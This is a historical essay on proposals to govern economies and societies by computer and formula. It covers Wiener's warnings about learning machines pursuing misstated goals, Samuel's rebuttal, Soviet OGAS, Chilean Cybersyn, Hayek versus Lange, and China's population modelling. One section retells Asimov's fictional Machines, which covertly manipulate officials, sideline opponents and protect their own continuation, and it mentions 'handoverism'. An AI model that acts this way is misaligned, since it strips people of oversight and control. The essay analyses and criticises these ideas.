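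He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice, a state that would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. He suggested that the cyberneticians add some anthropologists to their teams, and perhaps a philosopher. He then joined the first French cybernetics society, founded in 1950. That September he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, the editor, Albert Béguin, attacked a "race of technocrats" who recognised no law except measurable efficiency.

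Critics have continued to use the review. The French anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted it in *Règne machinal* (2021) and connected Dubarle's machine to the codes people scanned to enter public places during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group offered no evidence that the codes' designers had heard of Dubarle.

### Wiener's answer

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, called the review "very penetrating" and quoted it at length. In the 1954 revision he describes the machine as "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposive behaviour, and he did not expect it to seize power. He thought its great weakness was that it could not allow for the enormous range of things people might do, so it could dominate only a society whose members had become statistically alike.

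Wiener also distrusted the data. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he argued that steel production figures collected over many years do not measure the same thing throughout, because inventions keep changing how people make steel and what they use instead. The first aluminium skyscraper, for example, would alter all future demand for structural steel. He compared the economy to a game whose rules change about every ten years, and called the use of precise formulas on such vague quantities "a sham and a waste of time". This objection is stronger against forecasting than against bookkeeping, since a government can count this month's steel even if the count is little help in predicting demand in ten years.

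Wiener was much more afraid of people than of the machines. A person or a bloc might use the machines to tighten their control over everyone else. Leaders might also govern without machines, but by methods just as indifferent to human possibilities. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where officials were using game theory to make military policy. He had raised the worry earlier in *Cybernetics*, where he wrote that a better understanding of society might do enough good to outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power, but called this "a very slight hope".

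Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about the mechanism rather than the music.

### The badly stated objective

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had warned that a decision-making machine that could not learn would be "completely literal-minded", while one that could learn might make decisions its owners would never accept. By the end of the 1950s he had a working example of a machine that learned, a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program scored each legal move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing, checked which weights fitted the games it had won and lost, and adjusted them. After ten to twenty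 hours of this it could beat Samuel.

Wiener (1960) argued in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that such machines could escape effective control without any intent to do so. As a machine learns, its designer loses track of how it reaches its conclusions. It also works much faster than people do, so they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. If they cannot correct it while it runs, he wrote, they had better be sure before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

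In one of his examples, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. By the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody has enough experience of a real one to teach it. If the rules for scoring a victory leave out the country's survival, the machine may achieve a victory by those rules in a war that destroys the country.

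In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener wrote that the trouble with magic is that "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He now expected learning machines to follow instructions literally too. Learning makes a machine better at reaching its objective, but does not add what its owner forgot to include. A governing machine told to reduce unemployment might conscript the unemployed.

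People usually get what they want by taking a step, looking at the result and adjusting. Wiener wanted them to keep doing this when they worked with machines. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take control before it hit a tree. He suggested that a translation machine offer several versions of each sentence for an expert to choose from. He had less faith in fail-safe devices, which protect only against dangers already recognised.

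Wiener also argued that a society has to reconsider its aims as circumstances change, and he objected to treating either Marxism or free enterprise as permanent. So even a perfectly stated objective would go out of date. His argument is strongest for decisions that are fast or irreversible, such as launching missiles. It is weaker for a benefit formula, which a parliament can amend the following year, although the families it harms may have to wait until then.

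### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960, in an article he called a refutation. In the extract quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, barring malfunctions, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules.

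Samuel's reply is a fair answer to some of what Wiener had written. Wiener had compared machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up running their Roman masters, and a checkers program has no wish to run anyone. But the machine in the bottle factory does not need a will, because it only follows the owner's instruction to maximise output. Wiener was worried about exactly these subsidiary intentions, which follow by rule from a bad instruction. Samuel holds the programmer responsible, but Wiener had always held people responsible too.

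Samuel also accepted that the machine was faster than people, which was all that Wiener's argument about speed required. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's explanation that the program beat him because it could make a detailed analysis in a few seconds that would take a person years. He concluded that the machine was not superior to people in general, only fast and accurate. He added that people would have to understand a process before they could program it, so their control would grow with their understanding. This was a reasonable view of a program whose factors its author had chosen by hand, but not of later systems that pick up unintended aims in training.

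Burck distinguished the fear of superior machines from the fear that people would let computers make their moral and social decisions. He thought the second fear would no longer matter if computers surpassed the human mind, because their judgments would then be better too. But that follows only for judgments about means, not about goals.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel also noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, so letting them govern had hardly been tested.

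Wiener's argument about objectives has since become familiar among people who worry about AI. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a strong overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The writer was struck by the likeness, which suggests that, at least in that case, the argument was rediscovered more than passed down.

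### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist who wrote science fiction, gave a much friendlier picture in his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In 2052, great computers called the Machines direct the world economy. They calculate how much each industry should produce and where it needs workers, and officials and companies follow their instructions. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Then Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices some small failures, including a surplus of steel and a canal in Mexico that is behind schedule. He suspects that members of a society opposed to the Machines are ignoring the instructions, and he wants to outlaw it.

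Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him not to bother. The Machines treat disobedience as data and correct for it. They caused the small failures themselves to remove their opponents from influential jobs. Asimov's robots all obey a law against harming a human being or allowing one to come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves because they think humanity needs them.

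Byerley is horrified at first that people have lost their say in their own future. Calvin replies that they never had one, because they were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. The Machines do understand these forces, the law means they can be trusted, and the results are very good.

This is formally rule by formula, since people carry out the instructions, but in practice it is rule by machines because an official who refuses an instruction changes nothing. The public does not know how far the control extends, which is close to Dubarle's first condition for stable prediction. Asimov also gave the Machines an extremely vague objective, the good of humanity, and avoided Wiener's problem by assuming that they would interpret it kindly. Calvin's argument about control is weak too, since voters who cannot prevent a recession can still dismiss the government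 that handled it badly. Her position resembles what people now call handoverism, the view that putting AI with the right goals in control may best serve human interests. But she is a fictional character, so her opinion is not evidence that Asimov wanted such a world.

### Who wanted the machine

Wiener was sure that some technologists wanted rule by machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he called them "gadget worshipers", engineers and organisers of engineering who were impatient with human unreliability and preferred subordinates that never talked back. He suspected that many also wanted to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that seemed objective. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

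Wiener knew this world well, but he named no gadget worshipers, so we cannot tell from his account how common they were. He was also not typical of his profession. Steve Heims, who wrote an introduction to a later edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, reports that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him eccentric at best, partly because he refused to do more military work. Samuel disagreed with Wiener about the danger, but he expected people to stay in charge and did not argue that machines should rule.

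Despite Wiener's warnings, cybernetics later attracted people with more practical plans for running an economy by computer, among them Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked for the Chilean government. But Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was among the first to argue against rule by machines, which counts against the claim that technologists as a group prefer it.

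## Computer networks for planned economies in the Soviet Union and Chile

The first serious plans to manage a national economy by computer came from people in the Soviet Union who had learned cybernetics from Wiener. In 1950 the Soviet press began attacking cybernetics as a capitalist pseudo-science, and libraries withdrew his book. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes how specialists in military computing still read it in the classified sections of research libraries. Two years after Stalin died, three of them defended cybernetics in a philosophy journal, and by the early 1960s newspapers were calling computers the "machines of communism". Wiener clearly influenced these readers, although they adopted his account of feedback without his doubts about applying it to whole societies.

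In the Soviet Union, a central committee decided how much each industry should produce, and ministries turned its figures into orders for individual factories. If the committee wanted more tractors, somebody had to find the steel, the coal to make the steel and the wagons to carry the coal, and every change upset other plans. Clerks did most of this work on paper. Soviet cyberneticians saw this system as a feedback loop, in which planners sent out orders, factories reported results and planners corrected the orders. They thought it worked badly because the reports came late and nobody could do the calculations in time.

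### Kitov's proposal of 1959

Anatoly Kitov, an engineer colonel, was one of the three authors who had defended cybernetics. In 1959 he proposed a "unified automated management system" that would link computers at large factories and government agencies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, never supported it, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020).

Computers were scarce, and the army had the best ones, so Kitov suggested sharing them. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes his plan for a network of underground army computer centres for use in wartime. In peacetime, when the army had much less information to process, the centres could work on economic problems. The military did not want civilian work on its machines. Kitov's superiors removed him from his post, and the Communist Party expelled him.

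In 1961 he set out a version of his idea in *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume that the Academy of Sciences published just before a Party congress. The congress included cybernetics in the Party's new programme. In 1962 Aksel Berg, the admiral who chaired the Academy's cybernetics council, promised that the machines would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

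### Glushkov's OGAS

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took over after Kitov failed. He dictated his recollections to his daughter in January 1982, in the last days of his life. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, he recalls that he designed a national computer network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Aleksei Kosygin, who became premier in 1964. He sent the design to the government, which made no decision.

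The network later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". The historian Benjamin Peters, quoted in P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, describes three tiers. As many as 20,000 local centres in factories and other enterprises would have tracked stocks, orders and output. Several hundred regional centres in large cities would have collected and processed the local data and passed on what others needed. One centre in Moscow would have served the national planners. The tiers would have communicated over telephone lines, with any terminal able to contact any other, so staff at a factory in Minsk could have asked a supplier in Omsk about a late delivery without going through Moscow. Glushkov expected the work to take thirty years.

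Under Glushkov's proposal, the Party leadership and the State Planning Committee would still have set the targets. He wanted to change how planners calculated and how fast they learned what was happening in the economy. Gerovitch, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, wrote that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

Glushkov argued that the country could not do without the network. He estimated that managing the Soviet economy properly took about 10^14 mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and 10^16 by the mid-1970s. A person without a machine can do perhaps a million operations a year, so the work would need 10^16 ÷ 10^6 = 10^10 people, or ten billion, more than twice the world's population at the time. But by the same arithmetic, the economy of the 1930s had needed a hundred million full-time clerks, and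 it had run badly without them. Glushkov was estimating the computation needed for a perfect plan, which no country had ever had.

He also wanted to use the network to replace money with electronic payments. Officials struck this part from the first draft as premature and ordered the preparatory papers destroyed.

Western newspapers accused Glushkov of wanting rule by machines. He recalled a *Washington Post* article, headlined "The punch card runs the Kremlin," which reported that he proposed to replace the Soviet leaders with computers, and a *Guardian* article that called the network a KGB scheme for monitoring everyone. He blamed the CIA for both. He had not proposed to replace the leaders, and his work in factories suggests that he was careful about handing control to computers.

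One of Glushkov's projects used a computer in Kiev to advise operators at a steel plant in Dneprodzerzhinsk. Workers there burned carbon out of molten iron by blowing air through it, which took 12 to 14 minutes. If they stopped too late, the steel was fit only for things like beds. So they stopped early, waited 30 to 40 minutes for a laboratory test and then often had to blow again. Glushkov's team sent readings from the plant to the computer by telegraph, and the computer sent back advice. The operator stayed in control, because no director would have let a machine he did not understand run such expensive equipment. "Who will be responsible if the steel freezes in the converter?" Glushkov asked. The team then had the best operators run production without the computer for three days, and let any operators who needed its advice run production with it for another three. At every plant where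 they tried this, the results were much better with the computer. Steel output rose 10 to 12 per cent and soda output rose 4 per cent.

Glushkov went further at his own institute. His deputies had spent six months failing to divide up the office space, so he devised a procedure. Engineers would set a standard area for each type of equipment, and the institute would rank its departments. A calculation would then determine each department's share, and a deputy would only have to sign the result. Every week a computer would pick rooms at random for inspectors to visit, and a department that left its rooms empty would get less space the next time. This rule by formula suited Glushkov, who was tired of hearing complaints about rooms, but he still had to decide which departments ranked highest.

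### Two products and their shadow prices

The planners hoped to calculate the best use of limited resources as well as totals. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, had worked out a method for this after a plywood trust asked him how to divide its work among different machines. The method is now called linear programming. An invented district that makes only tractors and pumps can show how it works.

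A tractor takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 day of machine time. A pump takes 1 tonne and 2 days. The district has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 machine-days, and the planners have decided that a tractor is worth 5 points and a pump 4. If T is the number of tractors and P the number of pumps, the problem is:

- make 5T + 4P as large as possible,
- while 2T + P is no more than 100 (steel),
- and T + 2P is no more than 80 (machine-days).

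A plan to make only tractors runs out of steel at 50 tractors and scores 250 points. A plan to make only pumps runs out of machine time at 40 pumps and scores 160. The best plan is 40 tractors and 20 pumps, which uses all the steel and machine time and scores 280.

The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, the number of points the district would gain from one more unit of it. With 3 more tonnes of steel, the best plan would be 42 tractors and 19 pumps, for 286 points. That is 6 more points for 3 more tonnes, so the shadow price of steel is 2 points per tonne. The same method gives a shadow price of 1 point per machine-day.

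A factory manager who knows these two numbers can make sensible decisions without seeing the whole plan. Suppose an engineer proposes a generator worth 4 points that takes 1 tonne of steel and 3 machine-days. The steel is worth 2 points and the machine time 3, so the district would lose 1 point by making the generator. North America's technocrats counted only energy and had no comparable number.

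Orthodox Soviet economists disliked the method because it put a value on scarce steel and machines, while Marx had derived value from labour. Kantorovich shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. By then the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, under the economist Nikolai Fedorenko, was trying to extend this kind of planning to the whole Soviet economy.

Someone has to decide how many points each product is worth, though. If the planners decide that a tractor is worth 2 points and a pump 5, the best plan is 40 pumps and no tractors. Sixty tonnes of steel are left over, and the shadow price of steel drops to zero, even though nothing about the factories has changed. Kantorovich could take the objective as given because the plywood trust had told him what it wanted. A country has no such customer, and in the Soviet Union the Party decided on everyone's behalf.

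### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

The American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969. Peters thinks the Soviet leaders reviewed OGAS partly to find a response to ARPANET and partly because the economy was stumbling. In late September 1970, Glushkov took the train from Kiev to Moscow to present his plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. It met in Stalin's former office, according to the passage of Peters's book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016).

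He asked for at least 100 billion roubles and predicted savings of five times that amount on the first fifteen years' investment. He also warned the meeting that without the full system, the economy would be in such trouble by the late 1970s that they would have to reconsider the question anyway.

New East Digital Archive reports that Party leader Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised to back Glushkov, but neither came to the meeting on his OGAS plan. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, did come, and he saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. The meeting left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved", a phrase quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. In 1971 a Party congress endorsed only local information systems, with no national network to join them, but Glushkov kept pursuing one until he died.

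Garbuzov was one of many opponents of the network. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee as the main ones, and says the two agencies feared losing influence. Some economists had a better reason to object. They wanted factories to respond to sales and profits, as a 1965 reform had begun to allow, and thought the network would take money from that work. One of them, quoted in Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026), compared the computer centres to the pyramids, which he partly blamed for turning a fertile country into a desert.

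### Peters and Gerovitch on the failure

Soviet officials did buy many computers in the 1970s, and Gerovitch bases much of his explanation on how they used them. Each ministry built its own information system, incompatible with the others, because it did not want to share its data or its power. The computers also added to the paperwork. The number of documents circulating through the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than sixty signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Many of the figures were wrong because lower officials adjusted them to please their superiors. Gerovitch concludes that computers amplified whatever was good or bad in the system that used them, and the government had introduced them without changing who held power.

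Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, credits a draft article by Gerovitch as the basis for the book, so their findings are not independent. But Peters differs in emphasis, arguing that the Soviet state was too disorderly for a network, rather than too rigid, as readers tend to assume. Soviet ministries and agencies competed against each other under no effective rules, while the American government paid for ARPANET and its researchers cooperated. In his phrase, "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he adds that the planners' models did not account for the informal deals by which the economy really ran.

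The two accounts fit together fairly well. Gerovitch describes ministries hiding data from rivals to defend their own positions, and Peters describes how they could get away with it because nobody above them enforced cooperation. On Peters's account, a leader strong enough to discipline the ministries might have got the network built, but Gerovitch gives reason to think that such a network would have filled up with the same false figures. A reviewer for Furtherfield complained that Peters used the failure to portray the Soviet Union as hopelessly corrupt and paid too little attention to its cyberneticians' achievements.

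Peters also rejects the simplest explanation, that Soviet technology was too backward. His talk abstract *The Soviet Internet* (2016) points out that the Soviet military had working networks. This shows that Soviet engineers could build a network, but not that the country had the resources to build OGAS. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a count of 5,500 working computers in the whole Soviet Union in January 1970, against 62,500 in the United States. OGAS called for up to 20,000 local centres, which was a lot to build even in thirty years.

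The civilian planners were especially short of computers. Gerovitch reports in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that Fedorenko's institute, founded in 1963 to design a computerised planning system, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network had two computers. When the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

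American officials believed the plans. One of President Kennedy's advisers warned in October 1962 of an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics", and the CIA later identified 350 computer centres that might become part of a national network. Most of these had a single machine that was not connected to any other. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, convened a panel of experts, and Herbert Simon, who was involved, recalled telling him that the CIA's report was "a fairy story". When Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964, the only modern automated production he could find was at a plant that bottled champagne.

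### Stafford Beer goes to Chile

Chile had only about fifty computers, far fewer than the Soviet Union, but got further in building a network for a planned economy. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidential election of 1970 and began to nationalise industry. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over more than 150 enterprises, often with few people who knew how to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government who had read Stafford Beer's books on the cybernetics of management, wrote to Beer that he was now in a position to apply such ideas "on a national scale" (Medina, 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*). Flores had learned from Beer, who had learned from Wiener's circle, so this link is documented too.

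The system they built was called Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". Beer based it on his viable system model, which he had derived from the human nervous system. He held that any organisation able to survive in a changing world has five functions. In a group of state textile mills they would look like this:

1. The mills make the cloth.
2. A schedule keeps them from getting in each other's way, for example by needing the same lorries on the same morning.
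3. Managers oversee the group's daily work and divide money and materials among the mills.
4. Planners look outward and ahead, at new fibres or a likely shortage of dye.
5. A governing body sets policy and settles conflicts between present needs and future ones.

Each mill also has all five functions inside it, and the textile group is in turn one of the working units of national industry. Beer wanted each level to run its own affairs as far as possible. His technical reason came from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who had argued that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances. Thousands of things can go wrong in a mill, and no office in Santiago could have a good answer to each, so people in the mill had to handle most of them.

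Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a doctor, in November 1971. Beer recalled that he was about to say the fifth function was the president himself when Allende interrupted, "At last, the people." However, Beer's model included no mechanism for giving the people that role.

### How a problem travelled upward

The network was mainly telex machines, which send typed messages over a telephone-like line. Factories sent their figures daily, and operators in Santiago entered them into one mainframe computer. Using telex was sensible because Chile already had it and could not buy more computers.

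Engineers visited each factory, drew a chart of how materials moved through it and picked a few quantities to watch, such as stocks, output and absences. For each quantity they set three levels. Actuality was what the factory was achieving, capability was what it could achieve with its present resources, and potentiality was what it could achieve if it removed its bottlenecks. Suppose a cement works makes 600 tonnes a day, could make 800 as it stands, and could make 1,000 with a better kiln. Its productivity is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. Its latency, a measure of unused potential, is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. Its overall performance is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. These ratios let the same program handle cement, cloth and copper wire.

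The program, Cyberstride, compared each day's ratio with the earlier ones and estimated whether a change was a chance fluctuation, the beginning of a trend or a lasting jump. It would not report a fall in productivity at the cement works from 0.75 to 0.74, but it would issue a warning if productivity appeared to be declining steadily.

The warning went first to the factory's own manager. If the factory did not fix the problem within an agreed time, the warning went to the committee for that branch of industry. If the committee failed too, it went to the sector, and finally to the head of the state development corporation. Beer called these warnings algedonic signals, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. The rule protected the factory from meddling, since officials did not hear about problems it fixed in time, but a manager could not hide a serious failure for long.

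The operations room in Santiago was for problems that reached the top. It had seven swivel chairs in a circle, with buttons in the armrests that changed the displays on the walls. Beer left out tables and paper because he wanted people to talk instead of reading memos. The designers had to draw many of the displays by hand and project them as slides, though the room looks like the bridge of a spaceship in photographs. The team also worked on a computer model of the whole economy so that officials could try out policies before adopting them, but did not develop it far enough for anyone to rely on it.

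The software selected what needed attention, which is real power in a busy ministry. But people decided what to do about it, so none of this amounted to rule by machines.

### The October strike and the coup

In October 1972 the owners of Chile's lorries went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. Food and fuel ran short. Flores and his colleagues used the telex network, which carried about 2,000 messages a day during the strike, to find out what each region lacked, which roads were open and where there were lorries with drivers willing to work. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* treats the strike as the network's great success. The network helped the government keep supplies moving, but Allende ended the strike in November by bringing military officers into his cabinet.

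During the strike, people typed questions to other people and got quick answers. Cyberstride's statistics had almost nothing to do with this. The strike had wrecked the normal pattern that the program needed for comparison, and people would have learned nothing new from a warning that a factory's output had dropped.

*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reports that by May 1973 about 27 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, which brought in more than half of the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system. "Some connection" could mean little more than sending in figures. The operations room was a prototype that never went into regular use. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, Allende died in the presidential palace, and the project ended. Its builders had had less than two years, in a country with severe inflation and an American credit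 squeeze, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether a finished Cybersyn would have worked.

### Who took part

Beer described the project as a way to increase freedom. He wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, since they knew the machines best, and to be able to sit in the operations room as easily as ministers. He also proposed giving households a dial to show how satisfied they were while watching a political broadcast. His team built some of the dials, but the government never used them. Even if it had, people could have used them only to respond to subjects the government chose.

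Medina found that the practice differed considerably from this talk. The engineers who modelled the factories mostly dealt with managers, because the engineers were in a hurry and managers had the figures to hand. Many workers never heard of Cybersyn, and those who did had little say in what it measured. The engineers were there to track output, though a worker on the cement kiln might have wanted to track dust or accidents.

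Critics attacked the project when the news got out in January 1973. The British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile run by computer", and an opposition magazine in Chile said the government was controlling its readers by computer. These claims were wildly exaggerated, but the critics were right that the design could be used for control. The factory's freedom to solve its own problems depended on an agreed waiting time, and a government that set this time to zero would have had a good tool for central control, using the same telexes and software. Beer was relying on the government's good intentions to prevent this.

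### Hayek's knowledge and Lange's computer

Both projects faced an objection that Friedrich Hayek had published before either began. His criticism of Saint-Simon was mostly about the mentality of engineers, but his economic case against central planning was more precise. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) concedes that if somebody had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic". It argues that nobody does, because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, whose small pieces of it often contradict one another.

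Much of the knowledge that planners need is what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships will sail half empty, and a manager may know of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. To send such facts to a central office, people have to turn them into statistics, which means treating unlike things as alike. An entry for 400 lathes leaves out that 30 are worn and 10 are on the wrong side of a river. Later readers added that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but could not write it down, as when a foreman can tell by the sound that a lathe is about to spoil the work.

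Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must decide, but that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. He thought prices provided this information. If a tin mine closes somewhere, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, but they do not need to know that to adjust.

In the 1930s, Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that a planner would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations, which was impossible in practice. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, answered that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that he would now answer "so what's the trouble?", because a computer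 could solve the equations in less than a second.

Lange regarded the market as a kind of computer, one of the oldest. It solves the equations by the same trial and error, but slowly, and it may overshoot or never settle, as booms and slumps show. Each wrong price along the way also makes somebody poorer and can put people out of work, whereas a computer can test a thousand wrong prices without doing either.

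He was more moderate than his famous question suggests. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He also accepted that shops should keep selling consumer goods through a market, which would test the computer's forecasts. He thought computers mattered most for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. A planner would choose an objective and the limits, then compute future shadow prices much as in the example of the district with the tractors and pumps.

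Lange was right that computers could solve the equations. They now solve linear programmes with millions of variables, so the objection he remembered from the 1930s has lost most of its force. They also answer part of the objection of 1945. With cheap storage and sensors, a planner no longer has to lump 400 lathes together and can record each one's location and wear. Glushkov's steel project supports this. Judging when to stop the blow seemed to require an experienced operator's skill, but an ordinary operator with a computer did better than the best operators without one. However, everyone at the steelworks agreed on how much carbon they wanted, and the computer used measurements of the iron rather than reports from people who might have had a reason to mislead.

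Soviet managers had reason to understate what their factories could make. A manager who reported that his factory could make 1,000 pairs of shoes would get an order for 1,000, so he reported 800. A faster computer would not have corrected the false figure. A manager who pays for his own leather and keeps part of the profit has less to gain from hiding what his factory can do, though prices do not make people honest. Faster calculation also cannot supply facts that nobody recorded because nobody knew they would matter until an opportunity came up, and planners cannot collect data on a demand that does not exist yet. Lange himself gave the example of television sets, which people wanted only after there was a television industry.

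Beer's design dealt with Hayek's point better than Glushkov's did, because it left most decisions with the people on the spot and sent only the exceptions upward. The October strike suggests that a network can carry knowledge of time and place quite well if people are free to type whatever they know. But Cybersyn had no substitute for the price of tin. A manager short of tin could raise an alarm, but could not tell from the telex whether another factory needed the same tin more, so somebody higher up had to decide.

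Faster computers do not help planners decide what an economy should aim for. A market's built-in objective is to serve wants in proportion to the money behind them, which was a large part of what Allende's voters objected to. Lange's planner starts by setting an objective function, and Lange gives the example of maximizing the increase in national income over a certain period. He did not discuss who would choose the objective, or what a family could do about the choice if they wanted a flat this year instead of a steelworks in ten years.

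## Missile scientists and China's one-child policy

Glushkov and Beer modelled factories, but at the end of the 1970s a group of Chinese missile engineers modelled their country's whole population and concluded that each couple should have only one child. By September 1980 the government was urging almost every couple to do so. Scholars disagree about whether the engineers' formula decided the policy, although the episode looks like a clear example of rule by formula.

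Song Jian led the group. He had studied military science and control theory in Moscow. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a chosen state. A missile's guidance system, for example, compares the missile's course with the intended one and moves the fins to correct it. A review in *Science*, excerpted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), describes Song as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser.

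During the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), Mao's Red Guards persecuted social scientists. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Chinese by Wenxuecity (2024), military officials kept Song safe by sending him to a rocket launch site in the Gobi Desert. When the Cultural Revolution ended, the missile engineers had computers and powerful friends, while population researchers were only starting to rebuild their field.

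### From a model of the world to a model of births

Song's idea came from Europe, and before that partly from the United States. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had designed automatic controls for radar and guns in the Second World War. In the early 1970s he built a computer model of the world for the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about unlimited growth. The model linked population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution through feedback. For instance, more people need more factories, which use up resources and cause pollution, and the pollution eventually raises the death rate. The Club's report *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a larger model of the same kind and warned that population and industry would collapse before 2100 if growth continued unchecked. Economists objected that much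 of this was guesswork, and William Nordhaus titled his 1973 review of Forrester's book "Measurement without Data".

Geert Jan Olsder and René Strijbos, two Dutch mathematicians at Twente University of Technology, saw such a model as something to steer. They published an optimisation study of it in *World Dynamics* (Olsder and Strijbos, 1974), then turned to the narrower problem of steering a single country's population.

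Song met Olsder in 1975, when he visited Twente with a Chinese delegation, and again in 1978 at a conference in Finland. Olsder told the Journal that he had talked about the warnings of limited resources and about applying mathematical models to birth rates, and that Song was very interested. Liang Zhongtang, an economist who opposed the one-child policy from inside the system, gives the Chinese side in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009), an essay on the policy's background. Li Guangyuan, one of Song's colleagues, told Liang that Song came back from Europe in 1978 with a stack of papers on population forecasting and gave them to Li, who then went to the State Statistical Bureau and the Ministry of Public Security for Chinese data. The two accounts fit together well, so this is one of the better documented cases of an idea passing from one group of technologists to another.

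### Births as the steering

The core of the Dutch model is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 20 million people in a country are 30 years old, and that two in every thousand of them die within the year. If nobody moves in or out, the country will have 20,000,000 × 0.998 = 19,960,000 people aged 31 next year. The same calculation works for every other age and can be repeated for any number of years. It requires only the current population and death rate at each age.

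The sum cannot produce the number of newborn babies, because they were not alive the year before, so somebody has to supply that number for every future year. In control theory, a quantity that the controller can set, such as the angle of a missile's fins, is called a control variable. In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos made births the control variable and asked how a government could reduce an overly large population to a chosen size as quickly as possible.

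The quickest solution is to cut births immediately to their final level and wait a lifetime for the larger generations to die, but in the meantime the country would have too few workers to support its old people. Olsder and Strijbos therefore required people of working age to make up at least a certain share of the population at all times. In their solutions, births fell in steps. They wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems" of running such a programme, which is reasonable in a mathematics paper, though a government would have to consider those problems.

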